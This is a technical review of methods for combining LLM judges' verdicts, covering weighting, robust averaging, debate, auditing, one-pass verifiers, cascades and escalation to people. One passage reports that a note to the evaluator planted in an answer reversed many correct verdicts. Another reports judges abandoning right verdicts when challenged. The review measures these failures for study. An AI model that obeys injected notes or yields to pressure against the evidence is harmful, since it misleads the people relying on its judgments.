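Weighting judges by accuracy normally requires reference labels, but a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority verdicts, and measures each judge's errors against them. It then uses those error rates to weight the votes and revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

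Agreement between judges depends on their accuracy, so their accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree. Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If good and bad cases are equally common, each judge is equally accurate on both, and errors are independent, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C.

*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) also uses the text of the case. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reads each case and estimates the probability that the right verdict is "yes". Each judge gets two skill scores, one for cases where the right verdict is "yes" and one for "no". Training adjusts GPT-2 and the skill scores until together they predict the judges' votes, with a penalty that keeps overconfident judges from dominating. The method then reaches a verdict by updating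 GPT-2's estimate with each judge's vote, weighted by skill.

The researchers tested it on three tasks, in which the judges decided whether a reply in a dialogue contained invented information (HaluEval), whether an answer was true (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies people had preferred (Chatbot Arena). The small judges had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the large ones about 70 billion. In the version shown here, a judge's skill scores can vary from case to case.

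| Judges and task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | SkillAggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 small judges, HaluEval | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| 8 small judges, TruthfulQA | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| 9 small judges, Chatbot Arena | 63.9% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| 5 large judges, HaluEval | 80.8% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| 5 large judges, TruthfulQA | 83.6% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 5 large judges, Chatbot Arena | 70.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% |

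Dawid–Skene never gained more than 0.8 points. SkillAggregation's large gains were all on HaluEval, and much of the improvement there came from GPT-2 rather than the weights. When Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 only to imitate the small judges' majority verdicts, it scored 78.8% on its own, which accounts for more than half of the improvement.

Removing position bias improved Chatbot Arena results more than either weighting method, SkillAggregation or Dawid–Skene. Judging each pair in both orders raised the small judges' majority vote from 63.9% to 66.3%. After that, SkillAggregation added 0.6 points and Dawid–Skene 0.1. This suggests that the weights had helped partly by reducing the influence of judges that favored one position.

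The method still uses some labels. Sun and colleagues used 250 labeled cases to choose its settings and a small labeled sample to drop judges that performed near chance. It also needs many unlabeled cases, since with only 1,000 it didn't reliably beat a majority vote.

### When weighting rewards shared errors

Accuracy estimates based on agreement can be badly wrong when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose judges A, B and C again have true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but B and C share enough errors to agree on 80% of cases instead of 62%. The correlation between B's and C's errors is then 0.49, while A's errors remain independent.

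Dawid–Skene attributes the extra agreement between B and C to skill. From the three agreement rates, it would estimate accuracies of 75% for A, 97% for B and 82% for C. A is the most accurate judge, but it would get the least weight because it disagrees with B and C when they are wrong together. B's weight would exceed the other two combined, so the panel would always follow B and be right 80% of the time, compared with 83% for a simple majority and 90% for A alone.

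Reference labels would prevent this mistake, but they can't produce a correct verdict when every judge is wrong. In Kohli's study, weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an ideal panel of independent judges. Sun and colleagues list correlated errors as a limitation of their method.

Kuai and colleagues tried to correct for shared errors directly. They first had 18 models answer 1,000 biology and psychology questions, then used two measures of how much the models' errors overlapped. The first is how often two models fail the same question, beyond what would be expected from its difficulty. It gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. The second is how often two models that both fail a question choose the same wrong option, adjusted for how often other models choose it.

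Each judge's weight is then proportional to

accuracy^κ × exp(−η₁R − η₂T),

where R is the judge's average overlap with the other judges and T is its overlap with the model whose answer it is marking. The constants κ, η₁ and η₂, which the researchers set on labeled questions, control how strongly each factor counts. The term T is useful because judges tended to be less reliable when they accepted answers from models that shared their errors. The rank correlation between overlap and this loss of reliability was about 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 0.45 on MATH-500.

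The penalties raised the three-judge panel's accuracy from 88.1% to 88.2%. Kuai and colleagues report a 3.5-point improvement over majority voting, but accuracy weights alone account for 3.4 of those points. A larger panel would be a fairer test, because the penalties can change little in a panel of three. Still, the measured overlap was much better at predicting where judges would go wrong than at helping the panel avoid those errors.

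### Averages that withstand a broken judge

Judges that give scores can also fail for reasons unrelated to how close the case is. If the software can't read a judge's output, it may record a score of zero. If two judges give an answer 4 out of 4 and the software records 0 for a third, the mean is 2.7 but the median is still 4.

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) extends this idea to judges that score several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. It treats each judge's scores as a point and finds the "geometric median", the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. Extreme scores from fewer than half of the judges can move this point only a limited distance. With a single quality, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and for accept-or-reject votes from an odd number of judges it gives the same result as a majority vote.

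They had 13 models score answers from three benchmarks and then replaced some scores with false ones. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of false score. In one test, each false score was set at random to the lowest or highest mark on every quality. With 30% of scores replaced, the geometric median of three small judges had a typical error of 1.18 points, compared with about 1.45 for the mean. Replacing 30% is a lot for a panel of three, because at least two of the judges then have false scores on about 22% of cases.

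The most extreme results came from false scores far outside the marking scale. When 40% of scores were replaced on one benchmark with a scale from 0 to 4, the mean's typical error was about 4,951 points and the geometric median's was 9.2. Neither result is usable, but simply checking that scores lie within the scale would have prevented the problem. That check also weakens the paper's theoretical objection to the mean, that one corrupted judge can shift it without limit. With the check, one judge out of three can shift the mean by at most 1.33 points.

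When the researchers replaced scores with zeros, or with the mirror image of the right score, the mean and the geometric median stayed within 0.3 points of each other. When no scores were corrupted, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the mean's, though the median increase was 0.9%. The mean was also slightly better when the added errors were random and unbiased.

Natural failures were usually much rarer than the injected ones. Unreadable outputs averaged 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, though the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of cases in the second. Developers can exclude any unreadable outputs they detect, so a robust average is most useful against failures that look like ordinary scores.

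A robust average does not protect against a bias that most judges share, since the median then lies among the biased scores. It can also discard a valid minority view. The median of the examiners' marks for C1 is 7, and it would still be 7 whether the strict examiner gave 1 or 6. The mean is 5.3, barely above the pass mark, which shows that the case is close.

### Letting judges debate

Voting and weighting combine the judges' verdicts without changing them. In a debate, judges read each other's reasoning and can change their verdicts before the panel decides. For example, a judge that overlooked a missing citation may correct its verdict when another judge points out the omission.

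Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, ran debates among seven copies of the same model. The copies first answered separately, then read the previous responses and answered again, for up to ten rounds. A debate ended early if all seven agreed, and otherwise the majority decided.

The researchers compared debate with a majority vote among seven copies of the model, in 22 combinations of model and benchmark. Debate was more accurate in 15, less accurate in six and equally accurate in one. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model tested, by 0.8 to 4.1 points on all six benchmarks. On BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 81.8% to 74.0%. Most of the reported standard errors were between two and four points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

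Debate helps if it corrects wrong majorities in more cases than it overturns right ones. If the first majority is right on 80% of cases, right majorities are four times as common as wrong ones, so debate has to correct wrong majorities at more than four times the rate at which it overturns right ones. If Llama's debates on BIG-Bench started from votes like those in the comparison, they overturned right majorities on at least 7.8% of all cases.

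Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats majority voting under assumptions that include at least one judge starting from correct reasoning. This assumption fails on the cases where correction is most needed. All 14 judges in Jain and colleagues' study missed the same 26% of invalid feedback, so a debate about those items would have started with no correct verdicts.

The proof also assumes that the judges' responses are independent once they interpret the task in the same way. In the mathematical model, each judge treats every other response as separate evidence. If six judges share one misreading, the seventh counts the same mistake six times and has a strong reason to abandon a correct verdict. Debate can spread an error this way, and this is most likely among copies of one model.

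Debate spread errors as well as corrections on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons. The number of correct judges varied widely at first, but after two rounds of debate, usually either all seven were right or all seven were wrong. A unanimous verdict after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than one from judges who voted separately. Using disagreement to find doubtful cases, as two-stage designs do, requires recording the votes before the debate begins.

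Most of the change happens in the early rounds, so Hu and colleagues added a stopping rule. After each round, the rule estimates how the number of correct judges is distributed over all the cases in a benchmark. It ends the debates when that distribution changes by less than 0.05, on a measure from 0 to 1, in two consecutive rounds. Debates stopped after two to eight rounds, and stopping early lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Because the rule counts correct verdicts, it needs reference labels. A developer could use it to choose a fixed number of rounds on a labeled sample, but not to decide when to stop debating a new case.

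Laddha and colleagues found that debate among judges lowered accuracy in every configuration they tested. In each panel, three small models separately judged whether a solution was correct, then criticized and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. Some panels combined different models, and others used one model at three temperatures.

The task may explain part of this, because the judges had the reference answer and so mostly had to compare two answers. On mathematics, eight of the 13 judges tested both ways were more accurate when they answered in at most ten tokens than when they reasoned at length. If extra reasoning by one judge doesn't help, critiques from several judges probably won't either, and each critique could lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict.

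### Comparing the points where reasoning diverges

A developer can have a separate model examine the panel members' disagreement instead of letting them persuade each other. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AgentAuditor, which does this for models that solve problems, in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. It isn't a method for combining judges' verdicts, but judges that write out their reasoning produce the same kind of text for a separate model to examine.

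AgentAuditor splits each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree. Solutions share a path while their steps are similar and branch where they differ. At each branching point, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of every branch, then chooses the branch with the better support. It repeats this until it reaches an answer, and it can keep more than one branch open so that an early mistake doesn't eliminate the right one.

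An auditor might simply follow the branch that most solvers took. To discourage this, the researchers trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches in which the right one sometimes had majority support and sometimes didn't, so the number of solvers who took a branch didn't reliably indicate whether it was right.

AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote across four benchmarks and four ways of organizing the solvers. Its advantage was clearest on questions where the majority was wrong but a minority had the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it chose the right answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 6.7% for an ordinary LLM judge that read the complete solutions. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the gap was much smaller, with 81.8% for AgentAuditor and 72.7% for the ordinary judge.

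AgentAuditor also overturned 2.7% of the correct majorities on GSM8K. Since the majority was right on roughly 84% of those questions, this lowered accuracy by about 2.3 points. With weak solvers, the wrong majorities it corrected easily outweighed this loss. The net gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points with solvers based on Qwen2.5-7B, whose majority vote was already right on 92–94% of GSM8K questions.

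The method works only if the right answer appears somewhere in the tree and the reasoning behind it visibly differs from the reasoning behind wrong answers. If every solver makes the same mistake, there is no point of divergence to examine. The method also requires a standard for choosing between branches, which exists in mathematics but is missing from some judging tasks. On C1, an auditor model could locate the disagreement over the missing section number exactly, but it would have no rule for settling it.

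## One-pass scoring verifiers compared with judges and votes

Debates and audits need several models to write at length about every case. A discriminative verifier only returns a number, so it uses far less compute than a generative judge. Whether it can replace a judge or a vote depends on what that number measures.

### What the score means

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a discriminative verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They replaced its last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from ten models, checked the final answers with a program, and trained the verifier on 11,420 problems that had both right and wrong solutions.

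Training teaches the verifier to rank right solutions above wrong ones. If a right solution scores r and a wrong solution to the same problem scores w, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(r − w), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 0 give the same loss as scores of 7 and 5. A small extra penalty keeps scores near zero, but the loss doesn't make scores comparable across problems. The verifier could score every solution to an easy problem above 1 and every solution to a hard one below −1. A threshold of zero would then accept wrong solutions to the easy problem and reject right solutions to the hard one. Such scores are suited to choosing among several solutions to one problem. Before using them to accept or reject a single solution, a developer would have to set a threshold on labeled cases and check that it works across problems.

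Decision models return probabilities, which are easier to turn into verdicts. The verdict is usually the most probable answer, which for a yes-or-no question means a threshold of 0.5. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that decision models differ from ordinary classifiers, whose weights fix the number and meaning of the possible answers. A decision model reads the permitted answers as text, so the same model can check a chemistry answer and rate an essay.

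The probability depends somewhat on how the developer asks the question. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked the decision model Jev 48 questions in two formats, as a choice between two labels and as a yes-or-no question. The probabilities differed by 0.055 on average, and one close verdict changed, so a threshold tuned for one format may not suit the other.

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about 80% of verdicts given with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured the average gap between probability and accuracy for 14 decision models and four generative judges. Jev had the smallest gap, 0.019, while the generative judges' gaps ranged from 0.038 to 0.087.

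Good calibration on one kind of case doesn't guarantee it on another. Li and colleagues tested Jev on whether chatbot replies contained invented claims, with no source text to check them against. It agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, though its average confidence was 91%. Two generative judges did about as badly, with even higher confidence. Calibration also differs between decision models. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests on preference data, Solar Decide's average confidence was 90%, but it was right 67% of the time.

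### The same mistake on every run

A discriminative verifier doesn't sample tokens, so its score for a given case can change only because of small numerical differences or a change to the model. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent the Decider the same cases twice, minutes apart, it returned identical probabilities. But when Jev ran 819 checks of chemistry answers five times each, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. All of those cases had an average probability within 0.1 of the threshold.

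In the three-term model, the noise is then close to zero, so an opposing bias larger than the margin gives the same wrong verdict every time. A generative judge with the same bias may change its verdict between runs, which at least shows that the case is close. A verifier score near the threshold can show this in a single run, but the score reflects d + b and can't separate the true margin from the bias.

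For example, in one of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets of cases, two trained raters marked learners' essays from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The researchers averaged the two marks and rounded halves up to get each label. In three of Jev's twelve most confident errors on this set, one rater had given a 1 and the other a 2, so the label was 2. Jev gave a 1, which matched one of the raters but will count as wrong however often anyone repeats the request. Jev was also harsh overall, with at most 4.2% of its marks in the top two levels, compared with 36.3% of the labels.

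Such biases vary widely between models with the same design. Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the worse of two answers. The note reversed 49.0% of the correct verdicts by the decision model Mercury-Decide and 23.3% of Jev's, but none by DReX-Max, another decision model.

### Voting over answers and voting over verdicts

Published comparisons of verifiers and votes often involve two kinds of voting. In voting over verdicts, several judges, or several runs of one judge, assess the same piece of work. In voting over answers, usually called self-consistency, a model solves the same problem many times and the most common final answer is chosen without a judge.

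Voting can find the right answer to an open question even when most solutions are wrong, because the wrong solutions can be split among many answers. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Out of 32 solutions, about 13 will have the right answer and about three will have each wrong one, so the vote almost always succeeds. But a judge that gives the right accept-or-reject verdict 40% of the time gets worse with voting, because its wrong verdicts are all the same.

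Self-consistency picks the most common answer across samples, so it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a weak verifier that relies on correct reasoning varying less across samples than incorrect reasoning. It also needs short final answers that a program can match, so it could be used to settle a competition problem but not to decide how many marks an essay deserves.

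Many systems combine votes among a judge's verdicts with votes among the candidate answers. In Montgomery and colleagues' study, the generative verifier judges each candidate solution several times and averages the verdicts. The system then groups the solutions by final answer and favors answers that appear often. A one-pass verifier that beats this system is better at selecting answers, but it may not be better than a panel of judges at assessing a single piece of work.

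### A small verifier and a large judge on the same budget

Montgomery and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to generate 128 solutions to each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and 64 to each question in LiveBench Math and GPQA. Their small verifier scored every solution from its final write-up alone, because including the solver's reasoning had made the verifier less accurate.

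They compared four ways of choosing an answer from N solutions:

- Self-consistency chooses the most common answer.
- Best-of-N chooses the answer of the highest-scoring solution.
- Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and chooses the highest total.
- Pessimistic verification takes each answer's average score and subtracts 0.5 × ln N/(n + 1), where n is the number of solutions with that answer. Rare answers therefore lose the most.

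In this invented example with eight solutions, the rules disagree.

| Answer | Number of solutions | Score of each | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| 112 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Self-consistency chooses 70 and best-of-N chooses 9. Both hybrid rules choose 112, a fairly common answer with high scores. The study reports results with 32 solutions per problem.

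| Accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Self-consistency | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Used alone, the verifier was less accurate than plain voting on three of the four benchmarks. Best-of-N selects the solution with the highest score, so a single badly overrated solution can make it select a wrong answer, and this risk grows with the number of solutions. If the verifier gives an extremely high score to 1% of wrong solutions, the chance that at least one gets such a score is 2% among two wrong solutions and 45% among 60.

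The hybrid rules beat plain voting on every benchmark, but the gains are modest. Each AIME competition has 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one more problem solved. The study averaged over many random draws of solutions, so the figures are precise for these 30 problems but may not carry over to others.

The extra accuracy required very little extra computation. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the computation needed to produce them, whereas having Heimdall, a generative verifier built on the 32-billion-parameter model, judge each solution once added more than 150%.

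The researchers then gave both methods the same total time for producing and checking solutions. On AIME 2025, with a budget of 13.8 minutes per problem, the hybrid was 15.3 percentage points more accurate than generative verification. The study's timings explain most of this gap, because they show that Heimdall had almost no solutions to choose from within the budget. Producing one solution and having Heimdall judge it twice took 825 seconds (13.8 minutes), and two solutions took 835 seconds. The hybrid could produce and score 16 solutions in 784 seconds.

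Plain voting would have had most of the same advantage. The hybrid never beat self-consistency by more than 5.1 points on AIME 2025, so at least 10 of the 15.3 points came from having more solutions. With a budget of 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to judge about four solutions, the hybrid's lead shrank to 2.8 points.

Generative verification overtook the hybrid at about 22.5 minutes, when it had time for fewer than eight solutions and the hybrid had time for about 30. Heimdall's verdicts were more useful per solution, but each took so long that generative verification came out ahead only once extra solutions had stopped helping the hybrid. Heimdall was also a reasoning model about 20 times larger than the one-pass scoring verifier, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size.

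Later work has extended these results. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) treats weighted self-consistency as a baseline and uses the verifier to guide solutions while the solver is still writing them. Subramanian made one-pass verifiers much better at choosing a response on their own by giving them a short reference answer to each question, written by GPT-5.6. A decision model then checked whether each of 16 responses agreed with the reference. The top-ranked response was correct for 87.2–92.8% of questions, depending on the decision model, while the best decision model reached only 79.3% without a reference answer. GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 91.2% when it scored the responses itself, but it cost about 16 times as much as the version with Jev.

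This weakens the finding that a one-pass verifier does poorly alone, but the verifier relies heavily on the model that writes the reference. Subramanian didn't include voting over answers, so the study doesn't retest the hybrid. The 22.5-minute crossover depends on the solver, the verifier and the hardware, and may be quite different for 2026 models.

### What one reading can settle

The reference answer helped because the verifier could compare answers instead of solving the problem. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Jev with GPT-6, a reasoning model, on several benchmarks. When the text contained what was needed for the verdict, as in checking an answer against supplied evidence, Jev was 87.3% accurate and GPT-6 88.4%. When the judge had to work something out, Jev trailed GPT-6 by 12.9 points on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles.

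Writing style also misled Jev. It chose the better answer 85.4% of the time when both answers had the same style, but 76.6% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborately written. GPT-6 fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Skywork, an ordinary scoring verifier with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate, although it beat both Jev and GPT-6 at choosing the best of four responses.

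Subramanian tested whether small size or the lack of reasoning explains the weakness. Kev-4B, a decision model with 4 billion parameters, scored 68.3% on JudgeBench when it answered a checklist of questions about each response. A generative model of the same size, Qwen3.5-4B, did about as well as Kev-4B on most benchmarks when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it scored 84.0% on JudgeBench but took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

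### Two decision models and three LLM judges

Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and the Decider with three LLM judges from their vendors' faster, cheaper ranges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts on nine sets of human-labeled cases. In two sets, the judges decided whether a chemistry answer or a health reply met a criterion. In the other seven, they mostly rated essays, conversations and answers to questions on a scale.

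Each decision model was compared with three LLM judges on nine sets, for 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in four. The Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five, but three of those eight were on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies whose labels were also in the Decider's training data. Many of the remaining comparisons were too imprecise to show that the decision model and the judge were equally accurate.

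Jev judged everything for about six cents in 29 seconds. The LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long, partly because each criterion was sent in a separate request. When they read all the criteria for a case at once, as the decision models did, they still cost 16 to 182 times as much as Jev and 18 to 200 times as much as the Decider. Turning off reasoning would have narrowed the gap, but none of the LLM judges ran that way.

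The researchers then took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with scales, which gave 84 errors per model. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) and the Decider's in 218 of 252 (86.5%). To estimate how much agreement to expect by chance, the researchers measured how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and label. That rate was 50.3% for Jev's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's.

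Some of these errors may be reasonable readings. In the six of seven sets that had several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But on the health replies, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors that the researchers examined. The LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev in 32 of their 36 verdicts on those 12 errors, compared with 10 expected by chance.

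The two kinds of judge may make the same mistakes because they have similar origins. The Decider is a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and a model closely related to Luna labeled some of the Decider's training examples. A language model keeps what it learned from shared data even after its text output is removed. Jev's training data are secret, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies to it.

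Voting corrected few of these errors. Like the jury of stronger models described earlier, the median of these three LLM judges nearly always matched Jev's wrong answer. It never beat the most accurate single judge, and it trailed that judge by 12.8 points on the essays. Adding Jev as a fourth voter didn't help significantly. In every set with scales except the essays, at least one of the four judges was right on 68.5–82.8% of cases, but the median can miss a correct verdict when the other judges disagree with it.

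### When combining them adds information

In a cascade, the decision model judges every case and an LLM judge replaces its uncertain verdicts. On the replaced verdicts, the cascade and the LLM judge are identical, so any gain over the LLM judge must come from the verdicts that the decision model keeps:

gain = (kept cases only the decision model gets right − kept cases only the LLM judge gets right) / all cases.

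On the health replies, Jev kept 270 of 406 verdicts. Among those 270, Jev alone was right on 18 and Gemini alone on 10, so the cascade got 8 more verdicts right than Gemini alone, a gain of 2.0 percentage points. This was the largest gain in Rao and Callison-Burch's main test, but it could be due to chance.

The table compares the best single judge with cascades that began with Jev. The researchers first chose the confidence threshold using the labels of the same cases they then scored, which inflates the cascade's results. They also ran a version in which they chose the threshold on half the cases and scored the other half.

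| Cases | Best single judge | Gain, threshold chosen on the same cases | Gain, threshold chosen on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Health replies | 79.6% | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Learners' essays | 29.8% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Conversation turns | 70.7% | −5.2 | −7.3 |
| Whole conversations | 59.7% | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Assistant replies | 54.3% | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Long answers | 71.5% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
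| Replies based on a fact | 70.6% | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Replies based on a persona | 74.6% | +1.3 | +0.8 |

With the cheaper LLM judges, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points in any setting, including those with more reasoning effort. Cascades that began with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points. When the second stage used more expensive LLM judges, the gain was at most 1.7 points over the best single judge in either price range.

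On seven of the nine sets, a cascade set up to match the best LLM judge cost less than half as much. On cases not used to choose the threshold, its accuracy ranged from 2.1 points below that judge's to 1.2 points above.

Li and colleagues obtained a better result with a stronger second stage. They fixed a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 in advance and tested it on 1,610 new comparisons. The cascade was right on 93.4% of them and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right on 92.5%. On the difficult JudgeBench comparisons, it raised Jev's accuracy from 81.3% to 92.2%, just below GPT-6's 93.0%. This gain was possible because GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 comparisons that Jev got wrong in the full benchmark.

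The gain over GPT-6 came from RewardBench, a set of easier comparisons, and may partly reflect faulty labels. In a sample of 400 of these, Jev and GPT-6 disagreed on 29. A human reviewer who couldn't see the labels sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on five, and couldn't decide on the other seven. If that pattern holds for the verdicts the cascade kept, some of its apparent corrections of GPT-6 were mistakes.

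These results suggest that a combination helps when its parts draw on different evidence, and that changing the type of model isn't enough. Answer counts measure how often a solver reaches each answer, while a verifier's score is another model's assessment of each solution. Combining them improved on plain voting by up to 2.5 points with 32 solutions. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges all assessed the same text against the same criterion, and combining their verdicts added little accuracy.

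For an ordinary accept-or-reject decision, a one-pass score estimates the margin with little compute, while a generative judge would have to be run many times to show it. A panel can average out biases that its members don't share. When the verdict requires reasoning, a reasoning judge or a reference answer is likely to help more than another quick reading of the same text.

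## Sending doubtful cases to a panel or a person

Extra verdicts are wasted on cases that the first judge reliably gets right, so selective judging uses them only where they might change the outcome. The system ranks cases by how doubtful the first verdict is, using a signal that is easy to compute. It accepts the verdicts on clear cases and escalates the rest to a stronger judge, a panel or a person. The cascades that start with a decision model work this way.

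### Coverage, errors and cost

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system accepts the first judge's verdict. The error rate among accepted cases is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. If the signal of doubt tends to pick out wrong verdicts, accepting fewer cases lowers that error rate but sends more cases to the panel or person, which costs more.

Suppose an LLM judge marks 1,000 answers at one cent each and gets 150 of them wrong. A person charges $2 per answer and gets 10% of the answers sent to them wrong.

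| Coverage | Errors among accepted answers | Error rate among accepted answers | Errors by the person | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 15% | 0 | 150 | $10 |
| 90% | 108 | 12% | 10 | 118 | $210 |
| 70% | 35 | 5% | 30 | 65 | $610 |
| 50% | 10 | 2% | 50 | 60 | $1,010 |

Lowering coverage from 90% to 70% costs $400 and prevents 53 errors, or about $7.50 per error. Lowering it from 70% to 50% costs another $400 but prevents only five errors, or $80 per error, because the judge gets 25 of the 200 additional answers sent to the person wrong, and the person gets 20 wrong.

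At 70% coverage, nobody reviews the 35 errors among the accepted answers. Escalation can't correct a confident mistake, and a second model might not correct it even if it reviewed the case. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort.

### Signals from a single judge

A good signal of doubt gives wrong verdicts higher doubt scores than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

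*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared several signals on pairs of answers with known human preferences. It used three benchmarks and four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The averages below are over the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark.

| Signal | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the judge states in words | 0.48 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Whether the verdict is the same in both orders | 0.70 | 0.66–0.77 |
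| Probability of the verdict in one order | 0.72 | 0.66–0.80 |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 0.75 | 0.69–0.82 |

Stated confidence was no better than guessing. Checking whether the verdict stayed the same in both answer orders was informative, but it sorts cases into only two groups and can't rank the cases within each group. Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders keeps more detail. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, whereas the first order alone would have made the case look clear.

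Averaging the probabilities from both orders worked only slightly better than using the probability from one order, and it took twice as many calls. But the second call also improved some verdicts, raising the smallest judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.7% to 80.7%.

Some commercial services don't provide token probabilities. A developer can then estimate doubt by repeating the request, though repetition doesn't reveal fixed biases.

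In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) varied the prompt instead. They gave the judge five prompts, each containing examples labeled by a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, these "simulated annotators" raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 on chatbot answers and from 0.731 to 0.755 on summaries.

Imitating real annotators explains only part of the gain. When the researchers put random labels on the examples, the AUROC was still 0.705 on chatbot answers, so most of the gain there came from varying the prompt. On summaries, random labels gave an AUROC of only 0.734, so the real labels mattered more.

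Badshah and colleagues got worse results from simulated annotators, with an average AUROC of 0.63 for their two smaller judges. However, they counted the five votes instead of averaging probabilities. Five votes between two answers can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so this method can rank cases at only three levels of confidence.

### Disagreement within a panel

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether disagreement between models predicts which verdicts are unstable. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged items from six datasets, on questions such as whether a reply was safe or whether an AI had written a text. The researchers then challenged each verdict, for example by expressing mild doubt or claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed.

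Repeating the request, adding random characters to the prompt or reordering the arguments changed only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Scripted challenges changed 25–71%, and a model that adapted its arguments to the conversation changed 62–91%. Where reference labels existed, 56–63% of the changes under scripted challenges and 70% of those under adaptive ones were away from the right answer, so arguing with a judge is a poor way to settle a doubtful case.

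The size of the majority among the nine judges' original verdicts best predicted which items would change. Its rank correlation with instability averaged 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for consistency across repeated runs and 0.37 for consistency across orders. Smaller majorities were associated with more changes in all 84 combinations of task and type of challenge.

Repetition may have done worse partly because the runs used temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. Few verdicts changed between runs, so most items would have looked equally stable. Measuring the majority takes nine models, while the other two signals need only one. The researchers suggest those two as a fallback for developers with a single judge.

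These correlations concern whether a verdict changes under pressure, not whether it is wrong. The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items. On an unselected sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts that changed after scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

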